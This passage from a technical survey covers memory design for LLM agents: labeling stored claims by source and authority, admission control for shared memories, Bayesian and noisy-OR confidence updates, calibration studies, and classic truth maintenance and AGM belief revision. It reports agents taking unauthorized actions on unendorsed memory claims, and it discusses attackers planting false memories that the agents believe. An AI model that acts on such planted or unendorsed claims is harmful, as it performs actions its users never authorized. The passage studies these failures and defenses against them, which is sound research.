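| The claim with its source in ordinary prose | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with its source in prose and an authority label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

Like Kwon's instruction, the general warning suppressed good and bad actions equally. The authority label blocked most of the bad actions without reducing the number of completed tasks. It classed each claim as authorized by the user, attested by a trusted source, or unendorsed. In a full run, a model identified the message each memory came from, and a program derived the label from the message's sender. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero over the 350 pairs.

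The newer models may explain part of the difference from Kwon's results, and the content of the label probably matters too. "Unverified" leaves the model to decide whether an unverified clearance is good enough, whereas "unendorsed" bears directly on whether it may act. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions when it saw the claim and the label without the source.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) also found wide differences between models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, they gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. Most of the stronger models could name the more reliable source 99% to 100% of the time. The researchers then swapped the two track records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far each model's choices shifted. The shift was 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 88 for Kimi-K2.6,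 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.4 did respond to other evidence, as its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports were independent of each other.

A designer therefore can't assume that a model uses a label just because it can repeat the label correctly. Telling the model how to use the label can help a lot. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, an explicit principle for weighing sources raised the effect of the track records by 39 and 47 points compared with a structured list of the evidence alone.

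Small models can follow a source even when they have been told it is worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to four-choice questions and stated how often the source was right. If that probability is r and the source otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by

log(3r/(1 − r)).

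This is zero at r = 1/4, the accuracy of pure guessing, and negative below that. Small Qwen and Gemma models moved toward the suggested answer when the source's stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. Explicit warnings against the source reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. These models have only a few billion parameters, so the result matters mainly to developers who use small models to keep the cost of an agent's memory low.

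### A second source

Kwon's agents could not check the clearance in their memory, so they could only trust it or refuse to decide. Kwon then gave three of the models an official directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. These models decided every request correctly without escalating any, even when the memory was a flat statement with no warning.

The test had only 30 decisions per model, and the directory was always right. An outdated directory might not have helped the agents. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they added a trusted record that settled the dispute. Models that had treated the track records very differently nearly all gave the right answer, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 100%.

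The server's access log would be a useful second source on the archive because it doesn't depend on what the colleague believed. Another agent's stored summary of the colleague's message would add no new evidence.

### From labels to enforced rules

A model may use or ignore the label on a record, but an enforced rule is a program that reads the label and blocks certain uses of the record whatever the model decides. For example, an agent could see that "nobody uses the archive" is labeled "reported claim" and still delete the archive. Under an enforced rule, the deletion tool would not run until a record from the access log was present.

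*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies such a rule when the agent retrieves its memories. Each claim is labeled with a kind, which ranges from description to permission, and with an authority and a scope. The system takes the authority and scope from the user's own words and from its record of the channel through which a sentence arrived. Before it ranks search results, it filters out claims whose labels don't support the intended use. If a sentence in an outside document purports to grant a permission, the system treats it as a description, so the agent can learn what the document contains but can't treat it as an authorization.

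Taking the label from the channel is especially important when someone may be trying to plant false memories. An attacker can write confidently and name an impressive source, and Kwon's results show that agents believe both. Preserving hedges doesn't help if the attacker leaves them out. A record of which account or tool delivered the text is harder to fake, because the wording of the text doesn't affect it.

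Rules can also fail, because they depend on the accuracy of the field they check. If a false statement is labeled as coming from a trusted source, the rule accepts it every time, while a model might have detected that something was odd.

### Deciding what enters a shared memory

When several agents share a knowledge base, one bad record can mislead all of them. Restatements of the same claim can also seem to confirm each other more convincingly when they come from different agents. Admission control checks each proposed record before the other agents can see it.

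Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared eight policies for deciding which beliefs enter shared memory. In their live test, six agents work for six rounds. Each receives documents, sees the shared beliefs and proposes new ones. The admission policy then promotes each proposal to shared memory, asks for more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. The team can see only promoted proposals. At the end, another agent answers a question from the shared memory alone. The researchers wrote all the scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies of each other.

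They ran 100 configurations with each of four models. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 5, in percent:

| Admission policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Final answer false | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 44 | 73 |
| Majority vote of the cited sources | 67 | 53 | 41 | 62 |
| A language model as judge | 47 | 44 | 19 | 40 |
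| Require two independent sources | 25 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 12 | 35 | 6 | 60 |

Correct answers are shown as a percentage of the scenarios that contained a true value to find. The judge admitted false claims slightly more often than true ones, so it reduced errors only by admitting fewer claims overall. The Llama 3.1 8B judge also admitted true and false claims at nearly the same rate, and the judges based on Qwen and Gemma admitted almost everything. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a Qwen model that checked whether the conversation supported new memories. The model kept about 90% of the valid memories, but even with the most careful procedure it also admitted 76.9% of the unsupported ones.

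Requiring an authoritative source was the only rule that kept false answers low (6% to 9% across the four models) and still let the final agent answer most questions. But the scenarios favoured this rule, because many of them supplied the true claim in an official register. In one group that didn't, the final agent never gave a correct answer. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, the copy usually passed the rule, and 70% of the final answers were false.

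The rule requiring two independent sources blocked every word-for-word copy but accepted most reworded ones. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that used exact information about which documents were copies. It rejected every copy, whether the claim was true or false. But it still admitted 95% of the false claims that had a separately written second source, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

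Two existing products did little to keep false beliefs out of the store. Mem0's process for adding memories merged duplicates but left about as many false beliefs in the store as admitting everything did. A-MemGuard's consistency check rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims, because most of those claims agreed with the documents they cited.

Once a false belief was in the store with nothing to contradict it, the final agent repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases. This is largely because the prompt described the memory as vetted and told the agent to use nothing else. The results are more informative for stores that held one false belief and one true one, where only 15% of answers gave the false value alone and another 29% gave both. All of these cases came from scenarios in which an official document confirmed the true claim two rounds later. An admission policy that rejects a claim because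 it conflicts with an existing record could therefore discard the evidence that would have exposed a mistake.

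## How should an agent store and update its confidence?

When two sources disagree about the archive, an agent can keep both claims and give each a probability instead of discarding one. A number is more precise than a hedge such as "reportedly", which some models ignore, but the agent has to update it by the right amount when evidence arrives. Statements stored at 0.9 should also turn out to be true about nine times in ten.

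### Belief states and Bayes' rule

An agent sees messages and tool results, never the complete state of the world. Researchers call this partial observability. The ideal memory for such an agent is a *belief state*, which gives a probability to every way the world might currently be:

b_t(s) = Pr(s_t = s | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

Here s is a possible state of the world, the o's are the agent's observations so far, and the a's are its actions. The probabilities add up to one. An agent that had these probabilities could discard its history, because nothing else in the history would affect what it should do next.

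Bayes' rule says how to update a belief state. For a single statement,

odds after = odds before × Pr(evidence if true) / Pr(evidence if false).

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.50 probability that nobody uses the archive. A colleague who is right 70% of the time on such questions then says that nobody does. The odds that nobody uses it rise from 1 to 0.7/0.3, so the probability rises to 0.70.

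The exact calculation is easy when the possibilities form a short, fixed list. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track where an object might be in a simulated house. For example, an egg might have a probability of 0.5 of being in the fridge, 0.3 of being on the worktop and 0.2 of being in the bin. If the fridge turns out to have no egg, the program sets the fridge's probability to zero and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

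Most of what an agent needs to remember has no such list of candidates. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that new candidates keep appearing as the agent works, and that updating every candidate after every observation takes a lot of computation. Suppose a folder is missing from the copy, and the agent is weighing whether the copying program skipped it or somebody moved it. If a colleague then mentions a permissions error, the agent has to give this new explanation some of the probability it had assigned to the other two. It would also have to work out how well a permissions error explains everything it has seen so far.

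### How BeliefMem updates a record

BeliefMem, a system Liao and colleagues released in May 2026, is an approximation. It is designed to prevent an agent from storing a wrong conclusion and then missing the evidence against it. For example, an agent might get a few timeouts from an online service, store "the service has failed" and stop calling it, so it never sees that the fault was temporary.

BeliefMem works in five steps:

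1. A language model reads each session and extracts short statements. Each has a subject, a predicate, a value, references to the messages behind it, and a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they support it. The subject and predicate, with any qualifiers, form an attribute, such as who uses the archive. The value, such as "nobody", is a candidate conclusion.
2. If the attribute is new, the system stores the candidate with that number, after raising anything below 0.7 to 0.7 and lowering anything above 0.9 to 0.9.
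3. If a later session supports the same candidate with strength d, the system raises its value from p to p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99.
4. If a later session supports a rival candidate for the same attribute, the system reduces the old candidate to 0.25 and archives its previous value.
5. For each request, the system ranks attributes by similarity and recency. It returns up to four candidates per attribute with their numbers, so the agent sees the rivals too. (PreCoMem, by contrast, hides its weights from the model that answers.)

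The formula in step 3, called noisy-OR, treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion. The conclusion remains unestablished only if everything so far has failed to establish it (probability 1 − p) and the new evidence fails too (probability 1 − d). With d = 0.4, p rises from 0.5 to 0.70, then 0.82, then 0.892. Real entries start at 0.7 or higher, so they reach the cap sooner.

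Liao and colleagues don't require the values of rival candidates to add up to one, so that a candidate's value doesn't depend on how many rivals it has.

Step 4 departs furthest from Bayes' rule, under which one contrary message would lower confidence in a well-supported conclusion less than in a weakly supported one. Suppose ten messages have raised confidence in "nobody uses the archive" to 0.99. A single message saying that the auditors use it cuts that confidence to 0.25 and adds "the auditors use the archive" at 0.7 or more. This caution is useful before a deletion, but one mistaken message could do the same to any record, and the next message in the other direction would reverse it again. Liao and colleagues criticize ordinary memories for flipping back and forth in this way.

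### Copies and independent reports

Noisy-OR assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and BeliefMem doesn't check whether they are. This table compares noisy-OR with Bayes' rule for reports from sources that are right 70% of the time.

| Reports so far | Noisy-OR, d = 0.4 | Bayes' rule, independent reports | Bayes' rule, copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
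| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.70 |

Noisy-OR slightly underestimates confidence when reports are independent, but greatly overestimates it when they are copies of the same report. If a colleague's remark reaches the store through an email, a meeting summary and another agent's notes, the value rises to 0.892 even though all three repeat one person's opinion.

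Many cases fall between these extremes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Two different papers that relied on the same wire report would give him a little more evidence, though less than two separate investigations. When errors follow a normal distribution and any two have correlation ρ, k reports are worth

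k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth 1.875. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies this to agents that read the same document. Further readings can correct a misreading, but they can't correct the document, and they help less when the readers make the same mistakes. For a real language-model agent, it estimated the correlation between such mistakes at 0.72.

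Strong models can make these adjustments themselves if told where the reports came from. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and explained exactly how the reports arose. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three reports if they are independent and as one if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers, including at two intermediate levels of dependence. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies a weight of about 2.9 instead of 1.

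An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol discard good evidence when the reports were independent. The root-mean-square error of their probabilities rose from nearly zero to about 0.21. A record of which reports are copies would therefore be more useful than a general rule.

In ordinary work, nobody tells the model where its reports came from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people, in either one news report or three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three reprints, while phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. A note saying that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either of these small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, accepted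 none of the claims.

Filtering out copies before the model saw them worked better for phi4. In a stream of real articles with inserted claims, filtering cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9%. But the text-similarity detector, which caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, caught none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Memory products reword most of what they store, which is another reason to record each statement's origin when it arrives. BeliefMem keeps references to the original messages, so a program could use them to remove some copies before applying noisy-OR.

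Other systems use even simpler arithmetic. *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier et al., 2026) examines a memory system that adds 0.1 to a fact's confidence each time an observation reinforces it. The system first has to decide whether an observation reinforces an old fact, updates it, replaces it or creates a new one, and it got this right only 20% of the time. With so many wrong decisions, even a perfect formula would produce poor confidence values.

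A designer could instead store the evidence and let the model weigh it each time, but that brings in the model's own biases. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models discount repeated evidence somewhat. But on arithmetic problems, when somebody suggested an answer, the models gave their own earlier view only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it.

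### BeliefMem's results

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo and on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg. The LoCoMo scores below come from GPT-4o mini and measure word overlap between each answer and the reference answer (F1). The ALFWorld scores are the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-Next-80B completed. ReadAgent is an older system that stores the gist of what it reads.

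| Version | LoCoMo | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| BeliefMem, candidates shown without numbers | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| BeliefMem, only the likeliest candidate kept | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| BeliefMem, no merging of new evidence | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 54.0 |

BeliefMem's lead over other systems is smaller than it looks. Mem0's developers report 41.0 on LoCoMo for their own system, which would leave BeliefMem only 1.4 points ahead. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem scored highest with half of the available training examples and scored 58.7% with all of them. Its score varied between 50.4% and 59.9% across six amounts of training data, with no steady trend, so luck may account for some of its lead over ReadAgent.

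The drop from 59.9% to 28.7% when the system keeps only the most likely candidate exaggerates the value of keeping rivals. That version does much worse than Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, so removing the rivals evidently damaged something else in the system. Showing the agent the candidates without their numerical values is a more informative test, and it lowered the ALFWorld score by eight points.

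Neither benchmark tests for the mistake that BeliefMem was designed to prevent. The team filled the ALFWorld memory before the test began, and the LoCoMo conversations are fixed, so the agent never had the chance to avoid a service and miss the news that it was working again. In a smaller experiment that comes closer, the team planted 102 wrong conclusions in the memory and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the planted one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions. But the researchers supplied those observations, whereas an agent at work would have to decide to look for them.

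### Is it the uncertainty or the notes?

A belief state also records what the agent has already seen, and this record alone might explain why it helps. Kumar and colleagues tested this with two versions of a helper program that the agent could question without using up a turn. Both kept track of the places the agent had searched and the objects it had found. If the agent asked about an object it hadn't seen, the "memory" version replied only that it hadn't been observed, while the "belief" version listed the places where it could still be, with probabilities.

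The belief version consistently did better with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments. Kumar and colleagues show the results as curves, without a table of scores. Note-keeping helped in some settings but didn't account for the whole gain.

Some of the remaining gain comes from extra knowledge that the agent could not have gained through careful note-taking. The researchers built the beliefs by hand from the game's own rules about where each object can start. In one ALFWorld task without these beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of turns looking for an egg in places where the game never puts eggs. With them, it got a list of the possible places, searched the sensible ones first and eventually found the egg in the bin.

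In the standard game every permitted place is equally likely, so the probabilities add little to the list. Kumar and colleagues therefore made some places much likelier than others and compared the full belief with a shuffled list of the same places without probabilities. Agents with either version completed about the same number of tasks, but those with the probabilities took fewer steps. Unlike BeliefMem's probabilities, which come from a language model, the ones in this test were correct by construction.

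### Are the numbers calibrated?

Confidence is *calibrated* if statements held with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. Liao and colleagues state that BeliefMem's values are "not calibrated probabilities". The second step of their method makes this unavoidable, because the system stores a rumour at 0.7 when the extraction model rates it at 0.3.

The quality of models' own confidence ratings also varies. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating the true chance of being right gives 0.1875. The best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer,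 but five of the 15 did worse than this baseline.

Newer models give more accurate confidence estimates on some tasks, but the same model's confidence can be close to its accuracy on one task and far from it on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents on question answering, the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, among models that judge answers, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15%.

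Models also err in different directions. When coding agents graded their own work in *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than ten points. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence would therefore make the underconfident models' estimates less accurate.

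Confidence estimates can rank statements usefully even when they are badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Choosing problems by the model's optimism probably widened the gap between its estimates and its results. Still, when a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate in about 71% of pairs. An agent could use such estimates to decide which record to check first, but not to decide whether a record is safe to act on.

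All these studies measure a model's confidence in its own answers or work, which may differ from its confidence in something a colleague said. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) deals with stored claims. It treats the model's stated confidence as one clue among several, including the claim's age, source and consistency with other records. The system uses a statistical model to learn from past cases how often claims with similar features were wrong, then corrects the resulting probabilities using separate held-out cases. Finally, it estimates the probability that a condition the action depends on fails, and weighs that against the harm that failure would cause.

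If deleting the archive depends on three claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 27% chance that at least one is wrong. If losing the archive would be a thousand times as bad as keeping it for another week, the agent should wait a week for better evidence unless the chance of a mistake is below one in a thousand. BeliefMem caps its values at 0.99, so no number of messages from colleagues could make the agent confident enough to delete the archive. It would have to compare the files and read the access log.

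## How did earlier AI systems keep track of their reasons?

In the 1970s, AI researchers began building *truth maintenance systems*, also called reason maintenance systems. Such a system records why another program holds each of its beliefs and identifies which beliefs the program must drop when a reason no longer holds.

The other program, usually called the problem solver, does the reasoning. Each time it draws a conclusion, it passes the conclusion and its premises to the truth maintenance system. That system treats each statement as a symbol. It records which statements support which others, but has no information about what an archive is.

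### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle published the best-known early design in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) briefly describes how it works. Each statement has a node, which is "in" if the system currently believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. A statement whose node is out may still be true, but the system has no valid reason to believe it.

A justification for a node has two parts, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node is a premise. The out-list lets the system believe something as long as it has no evidence to the contrary.

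The archive job might look like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The copying program finished without errors | empty | empty | in |
| 2. A colleague wrote that nobody uses the archive | empty | empty | in |
| 3. The copying run skipped a folder | no justification | no justification | out |
| 4. Somebody uses the archive | no justification | no justification | out |
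| 5. The new server has a complete copy | 1 | 3 | in |
| 6. Nobody uses the archive | 2 | 4 | in |
| 7. The archive is safe to delete | 5, 6 | empty | in |

Suppose the access log now shows that an auditor opened a file yesterday. The problem solver adds the log entry as a premise and uses it to justify node 4, so node 4 comes in. Node 6 was in only because node 4 was out, so node 6 goes out. Node 7 depends on node 6, so it goes out too. Node 5 doesn't depend on any of this, so it stays in.

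The system doesn't delete anything, so if the log entry turns out to come from a backup program, node 4 goes out again and nodes 6 and 7 come back in without the problem solver repeating its reasoning. If node 7 had had a second justification that didn't involve node 6, it would have stayed in throughout.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Two summaries that cite only each other would satisfy each other's justifications, but neither can be "in" (believed) without a chain of reasons that leads outside the circle.

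The system can also work backwards from a contradiction. Suppose the log entry was a false alarm, but a comparison of the two servers finds a folder missing from the new one. The problem solver marks the combination "the copy is complete and a folder is missing" as a contradiction. The system then traces the justifications back to find assumptions, which Doyle defines as nodes that are in partly because another node is out. The comparison result is a premise, but node 5 is an assumption because it depends on node 3 being out. The system therefore gives node 3 a justification, which makes node 5 go out, and node 7 with it.

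This procedure is called dependency-directed backtracking. It takes less work than always undoing the most recent choice, which may have had nothing to do with the problem. In a small example puzzle from de Kleer, three variables can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, and always undoing the latest choice takes 14. Only six of those 14 are different, so a program that keeps its results and their dependencies can avoid the other eight.

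When a contradiction depends on several assumptions, the system gives up one of them, possibly the wrong one. De Kleer adds that resolving one contradiction often creates another, so a node can switch between "in" and "out" many times before the system settles.

### Defaults and missing information

In classical logic, new premises never remove an old conclusion. If Cn(A) stands for everything that follows from the statements in A, then

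if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B).

This property is called monotonicity. Reasoning with out-lists is *non-monotonic*, because when the agent learns that an auditor opened a file, it withdraws a conclusion it had drawn without that information.

Doyle (1982), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, defends reasoning from default rules as a way to act when knowledge is incomplete. A *default rule* has the form "A without B gives C". For example, a program may assume that a bird flies unless something indicates that it can't. If the program learns that a particular bird is flightless, it withdraws its conclusion about that bird but keeps applying the rule to other birds.

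Default rules can conflict. In one of Doyle's examples, one rule says that Republicans are not pacifists unless known to be, and another says that Quakers are pacifists unless known not to be. For a Quaker Republican, the program can follow either rule but not both, and the rules don't determine which. Doyle treats the rules as incomparable unless a higher-level preference ranks them. The same problem could arise in the archive if one rule assumed that nobody needs files more than five years old and another assumed that auditors need all financial records. Somebody would have to decide which rule takes priority before the agent could safely delete old financial records.

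The *closed-world assumption* is a database-wide default that treats any statement as false unless it is recorded or follows from what is recorded. This works well for an airline's timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist, but badly for an agent's memory, which contains only what somebody happened to write into it. If the agent finds no record of anyone using the archive, it should treat the matter as an open question. An access log would justify a stronger conclusion only if it recorded every kind of access.

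### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare two explanations for a missing folder, the problem solver has to adopt one, then switch to the other and have the system relabel the nodes. De Kleer worked on diagnosing faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to consider many incompatible explanations at once. His *assumption-based truth maintenance system* (ATMS) therefore stores each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

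De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an *environment*, and an environment that leads to a contradiction a *nogood*. The *label* of a statement n is a list of environments that meets four conditions:

- It is consistent, so no environment in it is a nogood.
- It is sound, so n follows from each environment E together with the stored justifications J (E, J ⊢ n).
- It is complete, so every consistent environment from which n follows contains one of those listed.
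- It is minimal, so no listed environment contains another.

To find out whether a statement holds under a set of assumptions, a program only has to check whether that set includes all the assumptions in at least one of the environments in the statement's label.

For the archive, take three assumptions:

- A: the copying run covered every folder.
- B: the colleague's message is right and still applies.
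- C: the access log records every access.

The log records no access since 12 March. Together with assumption C, this is a second reason to think nobody uses the archive.

For each justification of a statement, the system forms every possible union of one environment from each premise's label. It collects these unions into a list and discards any that contains a nogood or another environment on the list. The remaining environments are the statement's new label. For example, suppose "The new server has a complete copy" has one environment, {A}, and "Nobody uses the archive" has two, {B} and {C}. "Safe to delete" needs both statements, so its label contains {A, B} and {A, C}.

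Now suppose the colleague admits they were thinking of a different archive. Assumption B fails, so the system records {B} as a nogood and removes every environment that contains B. "Safe to delete" still holds because it follows from A and C.

But A and C can't both be true. The copying program had to read the files on 2 April, so a complete log would show those reads, but this log is empty. Once the problem solver reports the conflict, the system records {A, C} as a nogood.

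| Statement | Label at first | After B fails | After A and C conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copying program finished without errors | { } | { } | { } |
| The new server has a complete copy | {A} | {A} | {A} |
| Nobody uses the archive | {B}, {C} | {C} | {C} |
| The archive is safe to delete | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A, C} | none |

The empty environment { } in the first row means the statement needs no assumptions. "None" in the last row means no consistent set of assumptions supports the deletion. The copy may still be complete, and the archive may still be unused, but the agent can no longer hold both assumptions together on its present evidence. Doyle's system would have had to give up either A or C at this point. The ATMS keeps both as possibilities but prevents the agent from combining them.

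The same method can locate a fault in a circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) describes a circuit of three multipliers and two adders in which one output reads 10 instead of 12. Each assumption is that a particular component works. The prediction of 12 depends on two multipliers and one adder, so those three assumptions form a nogood, and at least one of those components must be faulty. Further measurements narrow down the 32 possible combinations of working and faulty components.

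### How fast the labels grow

With n assumptions there are 2^n possible environments. Twenty assumptions give more than a million, and a thousand give a number with 302 digits. De Kleer nevertheless considered a thousand assumptions practical. The system never lists all the environments, and small nogoods rule out many at once. A nogood with one assumption eliminates half of them, and a nogood with two eliminates a quarter.

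Labels can still become very large. Provan's example is a row of n switches, each assumed to be either on or off, and the statement that an odd number of them are on. There are 2^(n−1) ways for this to be true, and each must specify every switch because a single unknown switch could change the answer. With 20 switches, the problem solver supplies only 81 short rules, but the label contains 524,288 environments. A system like Doyle's can find one consistent set of beliefs for the same problem in time proportional to n.

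De Kleer and Provan disagree about how often this happens. De Kleer argues that somebody would have to construct such a case deliberately, while Provan cites a theorem that almost all logical expressions lead to exponential growth. The theorem is weak evidence about ordinary use because it gives equal weight to every possible expression, and most of them look nothing like the justifications for a practical decision. Provan argues more convincingly that few tasks need every solution. Before deleting the archive, the agent needs to know only whether "safe to delete" holds on the assumptions it currently accepts, and Doyle's simpler labels are enough for that. De Kleer's labels would be more useful to an overseer who wanted to see what would happen if an assumption were wrong.

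### AGM: revising beliefs without storing reasons

Philosophers and logicians approached the problem from the other direction, asking what any rational change of belief should look like, whatever program carries it out. The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in *On the logic of theory change*, published in 1985, and is known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's or program's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which already contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change it:

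- *Expansion* adds a statement p and its consequences without removing anything: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes enough of K that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

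To accept p, an agent first gives up the belief that p is false (contraction), then adds p (expansion). If p is "somebody uses the archive", the agent contracts by "nobody uses the archive" and then expands by p.

The guiding idea is *minimal change*: give up a belief only when forced to, and then as few as possible. This often leaves a choice. If the agent believes that the copy is complete and that nobody uses the archive, and has to give up the belief that both are true, it can drop either one. AGM collects the largest subsets of K that don't imply p, called remainders (K⊥p). A selection function γ picks the best of them, and the agent keeps what they have in common:

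K ÷ p = ∩ γ(K⊥p)

If the agent ranks those two options equally highly, it keeps only the belief that at least one of the statements is true. Ranking beliefs by *entrenchment* can guide the selection. For example, Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should usually keep its belief in a law of nature when a single observation conflicts with it.

AGM's most disputed principle is Recovery, which requires that an agent that gives up p and then adds it again regain all its earlier beliefs, or K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

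This goes wrong because AGM doesn't record where a belief came from, so nothing in the belief set distinguishes a basic belief from a conclusion drawn from others. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this among the main criticisms of the theory. Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no theory can succeed using only a set of beliefs and the logical relations between them, because a rational change also depends on the arguments behind the beliefs.

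In the archive example, when an agent contracts by "nobody uses the archive", the AGM principles allow it to keep "safe to delete". The second statement doesn't imply the first, so keeping it causes no inconsistency, and minimal change favours keeping it. Doyle's system would automatically withdraw "safe to delete". *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes this as a difference between foundations theories, in which a rational agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason, and coherence theories. Requiring a reason for every belief has a drawback, because an agent may have lost the source of a true one.

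Later versions of AGM use *belief bases*, finite lists of basic beliefs from which the rest follow. In a belief base, "safe to delete" disappears when the agent removes its premise, unless the agent also stored it as a separate item. The flat memory in the archive example stored it separately, so switching to a belief base would not have helped unless the agent also removed its conclusions from the list.

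AGM also assumes that new information should always be accepted, since p is always in K * p. This is risky for an agent that reads casual remarks and possibly hostile web pages. Other versions let the agent reject new information that isn't credible enough. Almeida and Casals also point out that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, and that the theory gives little guidance on where a system should get its ranking of beliefs.

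### Revising a mistake and updating after a change

An agent *revises* its beliefs when it discovers that it was wrong about a situation, and *updates* them when the situation has changed. The same new information can lead to different conclusions in the two cases.

Suppose the agent knows that at least one of two folders, Invoices and Contracts, is on the old server. That leaves three possibilities: only Invoices, only Contracts, or both. The agent then learns that Invoices isn't there.

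If Invoices was never there, the agent is correcting its beliefs about a server that hasn't changed. It can rule out "only Invoices" and "both", and conclude that Contracts is there. But if somebody has just deleted Invoices, the agent has to work out the effect of the deletion in each of the three cases. "Both" becomes "only Contracts", "only Contracts" stays as it is, and "only Invoices" becomes an empty server, so the agent can't be sure that Contracts is there. If it treated the deletion as a correction, it would conclude that Contracts is there when it may not be.

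AGM was designed for revision, and neither it nor Doyle's labels represent time explicitly. A system therefore needs dated records as well as justifications to tell the two kinds of change apart.

### The cost of writing down reasons

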